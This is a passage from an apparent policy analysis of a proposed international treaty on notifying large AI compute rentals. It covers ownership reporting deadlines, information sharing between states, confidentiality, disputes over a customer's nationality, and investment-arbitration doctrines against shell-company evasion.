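Under the clause above, a customer should have to report a new ultimate parent, a change of headquarters, a holding that crosses 25% or a new listed right. The 90-day updates that Scher and colleagues propose for chips would be too slow. If O were sold on the second day of a four-month rental, the notice could name the wrong country for most of the rental. A 14-day deadline would be more useful, and it would match the warning their draft requires before chips move. The operator could put the duty in its contract and suspend a customer that ignored it.

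Malaysia would also need help from other countries' registers. Under the OECD's model tax treaty, a state can't refuse a request for information just because a bank or a nominee holds it, or because it concerns who owns a company. If the notification treaty had the same rule, Indonesia could not refuse Malaysia's request on the ground that only F's nominee knew the answer, though Indonesia might still find that the nominee lied. If Malaysia checked O's owners with Singapore, Singapore would also learn that O was renting compute, without needing a separate notice.

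Confidentiality is harder to settle. The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues has to protect commercial secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Those two governments need strong assurance under a ban. Under the same rule in a notification treaty, they would see every large rental by Japanese, French or Indian companies that compete with American and Chinese ones, and Japan, France and India might refuse to join.

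A common body could instead give each home state the full notices about its own customers and publish only totals by country. Other parties would then have trouble using paragraph 4, because they couldn't see which customers to challenge. The body could reduce this problem by sending every party a list of rentals without names, showing the size and country of each rental and whether someone from another country holds a listed right. An experienced analyst could probably still guess the largest customers from it.

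The OECD's model also limits a tax authority's use of the information it receives, in principle, to tax matters. A compute treaty could limit the use of notices to supervision and counting, which is roughly what China would want. The limit would be difficult to police. If BIS opened an investigation a month after reading about O in a notice, nobody could easily prove whether the notice had prompted it.

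### When two states disagree about J

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify it, which is quick enough for a training run that lasts months. An unresolved case goes to a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus to act. If the dispute is over whether J is Chinese, those two members may be the states that disagree.

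A notification treaty therefore needs a rule for unresolved cases. The notices can go to both countries, as paragraph 4 provides. The common body could count J's 300 chips on a separate line marked "disputed". Neither side would gain by delaying, and everyone could see how much of the total was in dispute. If disputed chips grew to a third of all rented compute, the parties would need to rewrite the definition.

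### Empty companies and late restructuring

Investment treaties have two defences against companies that states suspect exist mainly on paper. One is a denial-of-benefits clause. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, lets a state refuse that protection to a company if nationals of a third state own or control it and it has no substantial business where it was formed. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), the arbitrators held that this right has no effect until the state uses it, and that a refusal applies only from the date it is made. Some later tribunals have let states refuse protection after a company had filed a claim.

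A compute treaty can't copy the clause because a notice isn't a benefit that H wants. The equivalent rule would be to skip any empty company when identifying the ultimate parent. If H's founder put a personal holding company, P, above H, and P had no staff or business, the official would skip P and O would still count as Chinese. The rule should apply automatically, because a host state that earns money from O would have little reason to use it if it were optional.

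The other defence is the doctrine of abuse of rights. In April 2010, Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011, the Philip Morris tobacco group moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company, Philip Morris Asia, which soon brought a claim under the investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015), the arbitrators refused to hear the claim. They found that the dispute was already foreseeable when the group restructured, that it had restructured mainly to bring the claim, and that the company had not proved that tax or other business reasons were decisive.

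The arbitrators objected to companies choosing a structure for its treaty protection only once the particular dispute was foreseeable. This is consistent with *Tokios Tokelės*, where the company was founded years before the treaty took effect.

The same reasoning could apply to a change that H makes shortly before a rental. Suppose P has a real office and a few staff, so the official can't skip it, but the founder placed P above H two weeks before O signed for 500 chips. The rental was foreseeable, because O's engineers had been negotiating it for months. Proving the purpose is harder, since the founder could have wanted P for inheritance planning.

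The arbitration over cigarette packets took four years to reach that finding, and O's training run might take only four months. A treaty could avoid that delay by reversing the burden of proof. If a group changed its structure in the year before the rental, the host state would use the old structure unless the customer proved another main reason for the change. The treaty would have to state that the old structure applies, because Malaysia would need a country to put in the notice. The finding against Philip Morris ended its claim without giving the company a different nationality.
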